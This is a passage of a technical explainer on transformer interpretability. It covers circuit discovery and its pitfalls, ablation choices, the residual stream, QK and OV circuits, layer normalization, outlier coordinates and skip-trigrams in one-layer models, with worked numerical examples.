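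The circuit found in a language model can also depend on the prompts researchers choose. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compared variants of the same task, such as active and passive sentences, and found that a circuit from one variant often failed on another. For some pairs of variants, neither circuit worked on the other's prompts. A circuit attributed to a task may therefore apply only to the prompts used to find it, or may be a mixture of several mechanisms.

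### Several circuits for one behaviour

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which made them small enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and a single circuit often had several valid interpretations as a set of logic gates. They suggest that this ambiguity need not matter if an explanation only has to predict the network's behaviour or help people change it. It matters more to anyone who wants to know what the network is actually computing.

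Circuits with different connections may still work in the same way. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, a family of open language models, for the task of continuing a repeated sequence. They used common tokens for some circuits and rare ones for others. The circuits had different connections but worked about equally well on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections that most of the circuits shared were enough for at least 99% of the performance. However, this does not hold for all circuits, since *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran a functional test on its own set of differing circuits and found that they were not interchangeable.

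Sometimes a model has more than one route to an answer. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, gave three small language models two-step questions, such as one that goes from *The Lion King* to Simba and then from Simba to Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their values from the simpler question about the film's main character usually changed the answer from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching the whole group changed the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed it alone. This was much more common when the model had low confidence in its original answer.

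A circuit may also not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits for six tasks in five models. When the circuits were made up of attention heads and MLP layers, ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit. With single neurons the gap was 29.4 points, but the neurons changed from one example to the next. In the median case, neurons that appeared in at least half of the examples made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit, compared with 88.6% for attention heads and MLP layers. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the models may really share components this heavily, reusing general-purpose ones for many tasks.

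That would not explain another of their results. Two popular automated methods for finding circuits produced circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components. The circuits one of these methods found for different tasks shared 56%. At this level of detail, the method seems to influence the circuit more than the task does.

### How the ablation affects the result

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the GPT-2 circuit that had scored 87%. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, its median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they replaced the ablated activations with values from a single other prompt instead of averages.

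Miller and colleagues argue that some of this variation is legitimate, because the ablation partly defines the task. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The model uses one of its connections only to get the positions of the tokens. Setting the connection to zero destroys this information, so by that test the connection belongs to the circuit. But patching it from another text doesn't affect the output, because the positions are the same in every text, so by that test it doesn't belong. When the same type of ablation was used to define the correct circuit and to search for it, three automatic methods recovered the circuit perfectly. A researcher studying how a model predicts a name can use zero ablation to include the parts that recognize that a name should come next, or averages to take that step for granted.

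In another experiment by Yavuz, on questions about capital cities, setting 12 neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had no effect. This alone doesn't show that the 12 neurons hold the answer. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so replacing them with activations from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. The model needed the neurons' constant output, but Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about any particular capital.

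Patching can also make a circuit look better than it is. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models trained to have mostly zero weights, which makes their circuits easier to read. It found that circuits could score well under activation patching and still be unsatisfying. Mean ablation led to much more complete circuits, but even these did poorly on causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

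### Do circuits recur across models?

In 2020, Olah and colleagues called their evidence for universality anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns in four image networks with different designs, but had not compared whole circuits.

Small networks trained on the same modular addition task (addition that wraps round, as on a clock) learn different versions of one solution. A later study seemed to refute universality because the networks' circuits appeared entirely different. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) re-examined the networks and showed that, under certain conditions on their embeddings, their activations form the same geometric shapes.

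The results for language models are mixed. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for modular arithmetic in the GPT-2, Pythia and Llama families were 52% to 82% alike in structure. *Beyond Patching* (2026) grouped tasks by the similarity of their circuits and got nearly the same groups, such as number comparison and subject–verb agreement, in GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. But a set of nine Pythia heads that might have served all the tasks had no significant effect on any of them. The paper attributes this partly to noisier measurements in Pythia. *What, Where, and How* (2026), which compares models of program code, criticizes most research for treating universality as a single yes-or-no question. It splits universality into several questions and finds that their answers differ.

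These findings fit together if models tend to learn the same computations but not the same arrangement of parts. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) makes this more precise for copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Their feature directions disagree when compared directly but match after a rotation. Since a transformer's residual stream can be rotated without changing the model's output, there is little reason to expect two copies to learn the same directions. The paper predicts that, after researchers correct for the rotation, tools that work on activations, such as probes, will transfer between copies better than tools that work on weights. Its results from a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70M are consistent with this prediction.

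## The residual stream and the two jobs of an attention head

If rotating a transformer's residual stream leaves its output unchanged, researchers can't learn what the layers pass to one another by reading the stream's coordinates one at a time. In their 2021 paper, Elhage and colleagues addressed this problem by rewriting the transformer's equations in equivalent forms that would be slow to run but make it easier to see which parts of the model affect which others.

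### A running sum

At each token position, the residual stream is the token's embedding plus the output of every layer so far:

x = embedding + attention 1 + MLP 1 + attention 2 + MLP 2 + …

The hand-built model that completed "Ice is not" has two blocks, so the final vector at "not" is a sum of five terms. The unembedding takes dot products, so each term contributes separately to every logit.

| Part | Adds to the stream at "not" | Adds to the logit of "hot" | Adds to the logit of "cold" |
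|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Block 1 head | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Block 1 neuron | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Block 2 head | (0, 0, 1, 0) | −2 | 2 |
| Block 2 neuron | (0, 0, −2, 0) | 4 | −4 |
| Sum | (0, 0, −1, 1) | 3 | −1 |

Dividing up a logit in this way is called direct logit attribution. An older technique, the logit lens, applies the unembedding to the running total after each layer. Here it would give "cold" the highest logit after the second block's head and "hot" the highest after the neuron. Elhage and colleagues prefer to separate the terms, because the running total is only their sum.

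Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel because nothing happens to the vector between one layer and the next. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying the vector by a matrix of input weights, and writes to it by adding another vector. Many papers call the vectors in the stream "embeddings", but Elhage and colleagues avoid the word because a vector often carries information about tokens other than its own, as when the vector at "is" came to record that the subject was cold.

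### Virtual weights

Because layers only add to the stream, one can calculate how strongly any layer affects any later one, even with many layers in between. Let *a* be the activations of an early layer's neurons, W_out that layer's output weights and W_in the input weights of a later layer. If *x* is everything else in the stream, the later layer receives

W_in (x + W_out a) = W_in x + (W_in W_out) a

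The product W_in W_out is a matrix of virtual weights. It acts like a direct connection between the two layers, although the model's files don't contain it.

Suppose a neuron in block 5 has output weights (0, 0, −2, 0), and a neuron in block 9 has input weights (1, 0, 3, 0). The virtual weight between them is their dot product, −6, so each unit of activation in the first neuron directly lowers the second neuron's input by 6. If the second neuron's input weights were (1, 0, 0, 3), the virtual weight would be 0, and the first neuron could affect the second only indirectly, through the layers in between.

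Virtual weights also don't depend on the stream's arbitrary coordinates. Rotating the stream by a matrix R changes W_out to R W_out and W_in to W_in R⁻¹, and R⁻¹ and R cancel in the product W_in W_out.

### Limited bandwidth

Layers can send separate information through the stream by writing to different subspaces. A subspace is the set of all vectors built from a few chosen directions, such as all vectors of the form (p, q, 0, 0). If one head writes only vectors of this form and a later head reads only the third and fourth coordinates, the later head receives nothing from the first. Attention heads can easily avoid interfering with each other this way because each typically works with only 64 or 128 dimensions of a stream that may have thousands.

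MLP layers need more space in the residual stream. If each has four neurons per stream dimension, a 50-layer transformer has about 25 × 4 = 100 times as many neurons as dimensions before layer 25, and about as many again after it. With 1,000 dimensions, about 100,000 neurons would send information through the stream to another 100,000. The embedding and unembedding also use some of the space, though Elhage and colleagues found that in large models they are concentrated in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions.

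Anything a layer writes stays in the stream until another layer cancels it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads free up space by cancelling earlier writes, which they call memory management. For example, a neuron with input weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and output weights (0, 0, −1, 0) could clear the third coordinate. If that coordinate is 3, the neuron's activation is 3, so it adds −3 and leaves 0. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, but they note that such neurons may delete information only under certain conditions. The neuron that reversed "cold" in the hand-built model likewise changed the third coordinate only when "not" was present.

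### Separate heads

In the usual description of an attention layer, the heads seem to depend on one another. Each head produces a short result vector, the layer joins these vectors end to end, and a single output matrix multiplies the whole. Elhage and colleagues show that this equals a sum of separate outputs. For two heads with results r₁ and r₂, one can cut the output matrix into two blocks of columns, W₁ and W₂:

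[W₁ W₂] · (r₁ joined to r₂) = W₁r₁ + W₂r₂

In a small example, the stream has two dimensions, and two heads with one dimension each produce the results 4 and 5. The output matrix has the columns (1, 0) and (2, 3). Multiplying it by the joined vector (4, 5) gives (1×4 + 2×5, 0×4 + 3×5) = (14, 15). Multiplying each head's result by its own column and adding the products gives the same vector: 4 × (1, 0) + 5 × (2, 3) = (4, 0) + (10, 15) = (14, 15).

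Programmers use the joined form because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. The separate form shows that heads in the same layer work independently. They all read the stream as it was before the layer, so none can use another's output. In the separate form, ablating a single head means removing its term from the sum.

### Where to attend and what to copy

An attention head computes its output in three steps. Let xⱼ be the residual stream vector at position *j*, and let Aᵢⱼ be the attention weight from position *i* to position *j*.

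1. Compute a value at every position: vⱼ = W_V xⱼ.
2. Average the values using the attention weights: rᵢ = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ vⱼ.
3. Convert the result to the stream's full length: hᵢ = W_O rᵢ.

Substituting the first two lines into the third gives

hᵢ = sum over j of Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

The attention weights are numbers that combine positions, while the matrix W_O W_V acts on one vector at a time, so the two operations can be applied in either order. Elhage and colleagues write the combined operation as h(x) = (A ⊗ W_O W_V) · x, where ⊗ means that A acts across positions and W_O W_V within each vector.

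The attention weights come from queries and keys. The score that position *i* gives to position *j* is the dot product of the query W_Q xᵢ with the key W_K xⱼ, which equals xᵢᵀ W_Q^T W_K xⱼ. (The raised T turns a column into a row, or swaps a matrix's rows and columns.) With all the positions side by side as the columns of *x*, the whole pattern is

A = softmax(xᵀ W_Q^T W_K x)

Softmax is applied to each position's scores separately, excluding later positions. The formula omits the usual division by a constant, which can be included in W_Q.

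The four matrices of a head therefore appear only in two products. W_Q^T W_K determines where the head attends and is called the QK circuit. W_O W_V determines what the head writes once it attends there and is called the OV circuit. Queries, keys and values have no fixed meaning by themselves. For example, doubling every query and halving every key would leave the scores unchanged.

Computing these products explicitly would be wasteful in practice. Elhage and colleagues mostly used models with 12 heads of width 64 and a residual stream of 12 × 64 = 768 dimensions. In such a model, W_O and W_V together have 98,304 entries, while their product has 589,824.

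### One head in numbers

Consider a head of width 1 in a stream of width 4, with three token positions. It has these weights:

- W_Q = (0, 0, 2, 0), so the query is twice the third coordinate.
- W_K = (0, 1, 0, 0), so the key is the second coordinate.
- W_V = (1, 0, 0, 0), so the value is the first coordinate.
- W_O is the column (0, 0, 0, 1), so the head writes to the fourth coordinate.

The third position is the present one. Its vector is (0, 0, 1, 1), so its query is 2.

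| Position | Stream vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (3, 1, 0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.787 | 3 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0, 2) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0.107 | 0 |

Softmax turns the scores 2, 0 and 0 into attention weights. Since e² = 7.39 and e⁰ = 1, the first weight is 7.39 / 9.39 = 0.787 and the other two are each 1 / 9.39 = 0.107. The weighted average of the values is 0.787 × 3 + 0.107 × 1 + 0.107 × 0 = 2.47. The head adds (0, 0, 0, 2.47) to the residual stream at position 3, so the stream there becomes (0, 0, 1, 3.47).

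The other route starts with the OV matrix, W_O W_V, a 4 by 4 matrix whose first three rows are all zeros and whose fourth row is (1, 0, 0, 0). It turns the three stream vectors into (0, 0, 0, 3), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 0). Averaging these with the same attention weights gives (0, 0, 0, 2.47).

This matrix has rank 1, which means that all its outputs lie along one direction, here that of (0, 0, 0, 1). The rank is still 1 with less tidy weights. If W_V = (1, 2, 0, 0) and W_O = (0, 0, 3, 1), the rows of the product are (0, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 0, 0), (3, 6, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0), each a multiple of W_V. In general, the rank can't exceed the width of the head. When a head of width 64 copies from a position in a stream of 768 dimensions, it therefore discards at least 704 of those dimensions and can write in at most 64.

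The two circuits can change independently. If the scores were 0, 0 and 2 instead, the head would attend mostly to position 3 and write 0.43, still in the fourth coordinate. With the original scores but W_O set to (0, 1, 0, 0), the attention weights would stay the same and the head would write 2.47 in the second coordinate.

A picture of where a head attends is therefore only half of an explanation. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found that in GPT-2 Medium the first token of a text receives 52% of all attention, although it is rarely informative. They attribute this to softmax, which forces a head's attention weights to add up to 1 even when no token is relevant. The first token is the only one that every position can attend to, so it becomes the default. In a model they trained, they added 1 to the denominator of softmax, which lets a head attend to nothing.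 The first token's share fell from 46% to 4%, with no loss of performance. Elhage and colleagues note that value vectors at such default positions tend to be small, so a head writes little when it attends to them. They therefore multiplied each attention weight by the length of the value vector before plotting the result.

### What the equations leave out

Biases are the least important omission. The neuron in the hand-built model had input weights (0, 0, 1, 2) and a bias of −2. If the stream had a fifth coordinate that was always 1, the neuron could compute the same thing with weights (0, 0, 1, 2, −2) and no bias.

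Elhage and colleagues also leave token positions out of most of their equations, because models handle them in several ways. In their own models, positional information enters only the queries and keys, so it affects where a head attends but is not part of what the head copies.

Layer normalization is harder to analyze. Before each layer reads the stream, this step subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale and adds a learned constant. Researchers can merge everything except the division into neighbouring weights. The division depends on the whole vector, so each part's contribution depends on all the others.

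The problem is extreme in two dimensions. Suppose one head writes (3, −3) and another writes (1, −1). The sum is (4, −4), its standard deviation is 4, and the normalized vector is (1, −1). If we treat the 4 as fixed, the first head supplies three quarters of the result. But if we remove that head, the standard deviation falls to 1 and the normalized vector is still (1, −1).

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured this error in GPT-2 Small. It compared direct logit attribution, which treats the scale as fixed, with the change in the logit after subtracting a head's output from the final stream and recalculating the scale. On average, the two differed by 49% of the true effect. A table of contributions like the one for "Ice is not" could therefore be seriously wrong in an ordinary model.

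GPT-2 models work almost as well without the division. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a fixed number, one normalization step at a time, and trained the model a little further after each replacement. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On text similar to the training data, it raised the prediction loss by 0.03 to 0.1, compared with losses of 2.4 to 2.8 for the original models. Longer training did not close the gap. Direct logit attribution was exact in the altered models.

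MLP layers are by far the largest omission. They read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication, so the description of the stream as a sum, the virtual weights and the bandwidth count all apply to them. But the simplification can't be carried through each layer's nonlinear function. MLP layers hold two thirds of the parameters, and Elhage and colleagues expect the share they can't explain to be even larger, because many attention heads interact with those layers.

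*Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments that removed layers from Mistral 7B, which has 32 blocks. Removing eight attention layers lowered the model's average accuracy on a set of tasks only from 0.703 to 0.697, while removing eight MLP layers lowered it to 0.534. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, accuracy stayed above 0.6 with up to 12 attention layers removed, but fell below 0.3 with four MLP layers removed. These results suggest that many attention layers are redundant, but the model still needs some attention, because without any it could not use earlier tokens.

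### Coordinates that should not be special

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers a few coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others. The account so far implies that no coordinate should stand out, because the stream has no privileged basis and a feature that points in a random direction should be spread thinly over all the coordinates.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied the effect in a model with 200 million parameters. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the stream's 1,280 coordinates sometimes took extreme values. They measured the effect with kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. Kurtosis is 3 for a normal distribution and for a sum of features in random directions. If 98 of 100 coordinates are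 split evenly between 1 and −1 and the other two are 10 and −10, it is about 23. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random.

Elhage and colleagues considered three possible causes and ran experiments on the first two:

- **Layer normalization.** The standard version treats coordinates separately. They trained a model with a version that doesn't, and the extreme values remained.
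- **Rounding errors.** Computers store numbers with limited precision, which might favour certain coordinates. But rotating a trained model's stream and weights together barely changed its loss. Models trained with random rotations between the stream and the layers also performed as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their streams was close to 3.
- **The optimizer.** Most language models learn with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step for each weight according to the size of that weight's recent gradients. They suspected Adam by elimination, because it was the strongest candidate left. They did not train a model with a different optimizer to check, and did not claim to have proved it.

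Adam depends on the choice of coordinates in a way that plain gradient descent doesn't. Suppose the gradient for two weights is steadily (4, 3). Plain gradient descent moves them in proportion to (4, 3), but Adam divides each component by its own typical size, so it moves them in proportion to (1, 1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), Adam moves in proportion to (1, 0), which is along the gradient.

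Later experiments support the suspicion but add other causes. Kaul and colleagues trained small GPT-2 models with their modified softmax and a single normalization scale for all coordinates. The kurtosis was 140 with Adam and about 3 with plain gradient descent, which needed eight times as much training and still predicted text less well. They also built a version of Adam that rotates the gradients at random before adjusting them, which brought the kurtosis down to 3 with almost no loss of performance. But when they restored either the ordinary softmax or separate scales for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose above 300 even with this optimizer.

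Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion with larger models of 1.4 billion parameters in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*. They combined Muon, an optimizer that doesn't adjust weights one by one, with a single normalization scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embedding. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for a model trained with Adam, and benchmark scores were nearly the same. Excess kurtosis stayed above 60 in every partial version of the recipe they tested.

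The 2021 account is therefore right about what the architecture can compute, but it doesn't predict which of many equivalent sets of weights training will produce. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the extreme coordinates are a by-product of training and represent nothing about the text, since the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input. If so, a large value in one coordinate of the stream is not evidence of a feature.

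## What transformers with no layers or one layer compute

Elhage and colleagues first applied their rewritten equations to transformers with no layers, then to transformers with one attention layer and no MLP layer.

### No layers

A transformer with no layers looks up the present token in the embedding, W_E, and passes the vector straight to the unembedding, W_U:

T = W_U W_E

The product T is a table of logits with a column for each current token and a row for each possible next token. The model doesn't move information between positions, so it makes the same prediction after "Ice is not" as after "Fire is not".

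A transformer with no layers predicts best when its probabilities match how often each token follows the current one. These frequencies are called bigram statistics, because a bigram is a pair of neighbouring tokens. Suppose that in the training text "hot" follows "not" three times out of four, and "cold" follows it the other time. The model uses only the current token, so it has to give "hot" the same probability after every "not". Training minimizes the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. This average is 0.56 if the model gives "hot" 75%, 0.65 if it gives 90% and 0.69 if it gives 50%. The ideal entries in the "not" column are therefore ln(0.75) = −0.29 for "hot" and ln(0.25) = −1.39 for "cold". A trained model only approximates this table, because it computes its predictions from a vector with far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary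 has tokens.

Despite its name, the unembedding doesn't undo the embedding. If it did, the model would predict that every token repeats itself.

The term W_U W_E appears in the equations of every transformer, since the embedding always has a direct path to the output. In larger models, other parts also account for some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path accounts for the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often handles word pairs that no general rule of grammar predicts, such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

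### One layer and path expansion

Let W_OV be the product W_O W_V and A a head's attention weights. A model with one attention layer is then

T = W_U · (1 + sum over heads h of Aʰ ⊗ W_OVʰ) · W_E

The 1 stands for the residual stream, which passes the layer unchanged. One can multiply out the brackets just as with ordinary numbers, where 2 × (1 + 3) × 5 equals 2 × 5 + 2 × 3 × 5:

T = W_U W_E + sum over heads h of Aʰ ⊗ (W_U W_OVʰ W_E)

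Elhage and colleagues use a method they call path expansion to rewrite the model's formula, a product with a factor for each layer, as a sum with a term for each route from an input token to the logits. A one-layer attention-only model with 12 heads has 13 routes, one direct and one through each head.

Each head's term contains a second token-by-token table, W_U W_OV W_E. Its entries show how much each next token's logit changes if the head puts all its attention on a given source token. The attention weights come from a third table, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, which contains the attention score for each pair of present and source tokens. These two tables are the OV and QK circuits from the previous section, extended so that their rows and columns correspond to tokens.

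Suppose the present token is "R" and the name " Ralph", with a space in front, occurred earlier. A head puts 0.8 of its attention on " Ralph" and 0.2 on "R" itself. The direct path contributes −2 to the logit of "alph", and the head's OV entries for "alph" are 5 from " Ralph" and 0 from "R". The logit is

−2 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 0 = 2

The only nonlinear step here is the softmax that produces the attention weights 0.8 and 0.2. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model. The first records the attention weights, and the second uses those weights whatever the tokens are. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the tokens, so the separate contributions of the source tokens add up. If " Sarah" replaced " Ralph" and had an OV entry of −1 for "alph", the logit would be −2 + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.8. In an ordinary run the new name would also change the attention weights. Freezing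 them lets researchers study what a head writes separately from where it attends.

### Skip-trigrams

Each head's term involves three tokens: the source token, the current token that attends to it, and the next token whose logit changes. Elhage and colleagues call this triple a skip-trigram, because any amount of text can lie between the source and the other two. They looked for skip-trigrams by searching the tables for large entries.

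| Source | Present token | Next token that becomes likelier | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| perfect | are, looks, is, provides | perfect, super, absolute, pure | Copying |
| lambda | dollar sign and backslash | lambda | A Greek letter in the typesetting language LaTeX |
| nbsp | closing angle bracket and ampersand | nbsp | The code for a space in a web page |
| Ralph (one token) | R | alph | A name that splits when no space precedes it |
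| Israel | K | nes | The Knesset, Israel's parliament |

Most heads in these models devote much of their capacity to copying. They attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and raise the probability of those tokens. This is a crude form of in-context learning, since a word becomes more likely once it has appeared in the text. *Differences in Copying Patterns as Depth Varies* points out that the weaker entries for "perfect" are words of the same type, so a skip-trigram can also indicate what kind of word should follow. A few heads depend mainly on position instead. One attends to the current or previous token, whatever it is.

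An entry read alone can still mislead. A head may have zero weight for a useful skip-trigram because another head already handles it. Scores in the QK table also can't be compared across different present tokens, and Elhage and colleagues found no clearly right way to put them on one scale.

The method also works on some models with an MLP layer. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) searched the weights of a one-layer model for skip-trigrams that end in a quotation mark. The model had a bilinear MLP, which multiplies pairs of inputs together instead of applying a function such as ReLU. In one head, 99 of the 100 largest weights belonged to a verb such as "say", "shout" or "whisper" followed by a comma or colon.

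### Why "keep in mind" also produces "keep at mind"

English has the phrases "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". A head that attends from "in" and "at" back to "keep" can raise the logits of "mind" and "bay". In this example, the OV entries for "keep" are 3 for "mind" and 2 for "bay".

| Present token | Attention to "keep" | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|---|
| in | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
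| at | 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 |

The head raises "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" along with the real phrases, and after "at" it even favours "mind". No choice of numbers avoids this. The present token affects only how much attention "keep" gets, and the OV table is the same wherever the head attends from. With *a* for the source, *b* for the present token and *c* for the next one, the head's effect always has the form

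f(a, b, c) = f₁(a, b) × f₂(a, c)

The direct path can hide the error in the final prediction by lowering the logit of "mind" after "at", but it does this whether or not "keep" appeared earlier in the text.

Elhage and colleagues call such cases bugs and found them often, but they say the factored form is probably a good tradeoff for the model. With 50,000 tokens, a separate entry for every triple would take 125 trillion numbers. A head's two tables have 5 billion entries in total, which the model computes from far fewer weights. The example also shows why reading the weights is useful, since someone who saw only the output would have no obvious reason to connect the model's raised probability for "keep at mind" with the phrase "keep in mind".

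In *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025) studied sums of the same form over source tokens, where one factor depends on the present and source tokens and the other on the source alone. They proved that one attention layer without softmax can represent every such function exactly if its vectors have as many dimensions as there are tokens, and that with fewer dimensions it cannot represent all of them. Elhage and colleagues' models have far fewer dimensions than tokens, so they can only approximate many tables that do factor.

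Two heads together can avoid the error. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), Jermyn, Olah and Henighan trained small one-layer models on random tokens with some skip-trigrams mixed in that shared a source, as the two "keep" phrases do. When there were more of these than heads, the models spread each one over at least two heads. Two months later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) explained how a simpler model with two heads learned many such skip-trigrams without any loss. In terms of the "keep" example, the method is:

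1. The first head attends from the present token to itself. It raises "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at", as if "keep" had occurred.
2. The second head attends to "keep" if it is there and then writes nothing. If "keep" is absent, this head attends to the present token and writes the exact opposite of the first head's output, so the two cancel.

The division is less neat in trained models, where each head has this role for some of the skip-trigrams. Even in the neat version, the OV tables contain no direct link from "keep" to "mind". The connection arises only because attention to "keep" takes attention away from something else.

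### Competition for attention

Elhage and colleagues mention in a note that attention weights depend on all the earlier tokens, because softmax makes them add up to 1. Suppose a head gives "keep" a score of 5, a programming keyword such as "def" a score of 10, and a marker at the start of the text a score of 0. With only the marker and "keep", "keep" gets 99% of the attention. Adding "def" reduces this to 0.7%, which effectively switches off every skip-trigram that starts with "keep", and no single entry in the tables shows this effect.

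Buck Shlegeris argued that a one-layer model can compute things that no list of skip-trigrams can, and Adhikari (2025) takes up this argument in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*. In one example, each text has three tokens, "red" or "blue", then "cat" or "dog", then "is". The next token is "yes" if the text starts with "red cat" or "blue dog", and "no" if it starts with "red dog" or "blue cat". A list of skip-trigrams gives each colour and each animal a fixed number of points for "yes" over "no". To predict the next token correctly, the totals for "red cat" and "blue dog" must be positive and the other two negative. No list can meet these conditions, because each pair of totals includes the points for both colours and both animals, so the two pairs must have the same sum.

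Two heads can do the task. The first attends to "blue" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the animal and writes "yes" for a cat and "no" for a dog. The second attends to "red" if it is present and writes nothing. Otherwise, it attends to the animal and writes "no" for a cat and "yes" for a dog.

Training can find solutions of this kind. *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* describes a two-head model that must give an answer for each pair of signal tokens drawn from 1 to 4. One head attended to 2 if it was present, otherwise to 3, then 4, then 1, and the other head usually had the opposite order. If the first head attends to 4, the text contains no 2 or 3, so that head doesn't need to raise the logits of answers for pairs that include them.

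Adhikari trained one-layer models on a bare version of the Mary and John task, in which two names appear, one repeats, and the model has to predict the other. With one head, the model gave each name a probability of about 50%, but with two it was always right. The first head raised both names' scores, and the second mostly raised the right name's score and lowered the wrong one's. Adhikari says skip-trigrams can't do this task, but that holds only if they ignore position. A list of skip-trigrams that also recorded positions could solve it by adding points for the first two names and subtracting them for the third. The "yes" and "no" example is stronger, because its tokens have fixed positions, so recording them wouldn't help.

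Skip-trigrams describe the entries in a head's tables well but don't fully capture what the model computes when several source tokens compete for attention.

### Finding copying heads with eigenvalues

The tables are too large to read entry by entry, so Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues as a measure of whether a head copies. A vector *v* is an eigenvector of a matrix M if multiplying it by M only scales it, so that Mv = λv. The number λ is the eigenvalue, and a negative λ reverses the vector's direction. For an OV table, a positive eigenvalue means that some mixture of tokens raises the logits of the same mixture.

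Suppose attending to "cat" raises the logits of "cat" by 2 and "cats" by 1, and attending to "cats" raises those of "cats" by 2 and "cat" by 1. The matrix of these effects has eigenvalues 3, for the two words together, and 1, for the difference between them. Adhikari gives the usual score as the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their magnitudes. Here the score is (3 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 1, the highest possible.

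A random matrix has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, so its score should be near 0. Elhage and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model had clearly positive eigenvalues, and reading the tables by hand also suggested that these heads copy. The tables are large, but the calculation takes little compute because each table is a product that passes through a head of width 64, so its nonzero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 64 by 64 matrix.

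They had doubts about the test, however, because a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make some tokens lower their own logits. A small matrix shows how:

| Attending to | Change in the logit of A | Change in the logit of B |
|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +2 |
| B | −3 | +4 |

This head promotes B whichever token it attends to, yet its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, and its score is 1. The sum of the eigenvalues equals the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3. Positive eigenvalues therefore guarantee only that tokens raise their own logits on average. In Adhikari's model, the head that mostly lowered the wrong name still had an OV score of 0.55.

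Elhage and colleagues also considered looking at the diagonal, or counting how often a token raises its own logit more than any other token's. These measures gave similar results for their heads, but none seemed fully reliable as a definition of copying. It is also unclear what should count as copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense from nearby words, rather than any particular word. This helps the model with pronouns and verb endings. They treated the eigenvalue test as strong evidence of copying but not proof.

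### Is such a model fully understood?

With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each expanded table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues say they understand the model the way one understands a huge linear regression, or knows what it means to look something up in a large database. They see no remaining mystery about the algorithm, and every number has a meaning. But there is far too much for anyone to hold in mind, and they say more work is needed to summarize the tables.

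Two years earlier, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) had argued in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that understanding a network requires a compact description, not just a complete one. A trained network's weights describe it completely, but nobody who has them feels they grasp how the network works. As an example of a compact description, three rules are enough never to lose at tic-tac-toe, even though there are 255,168 possible games.

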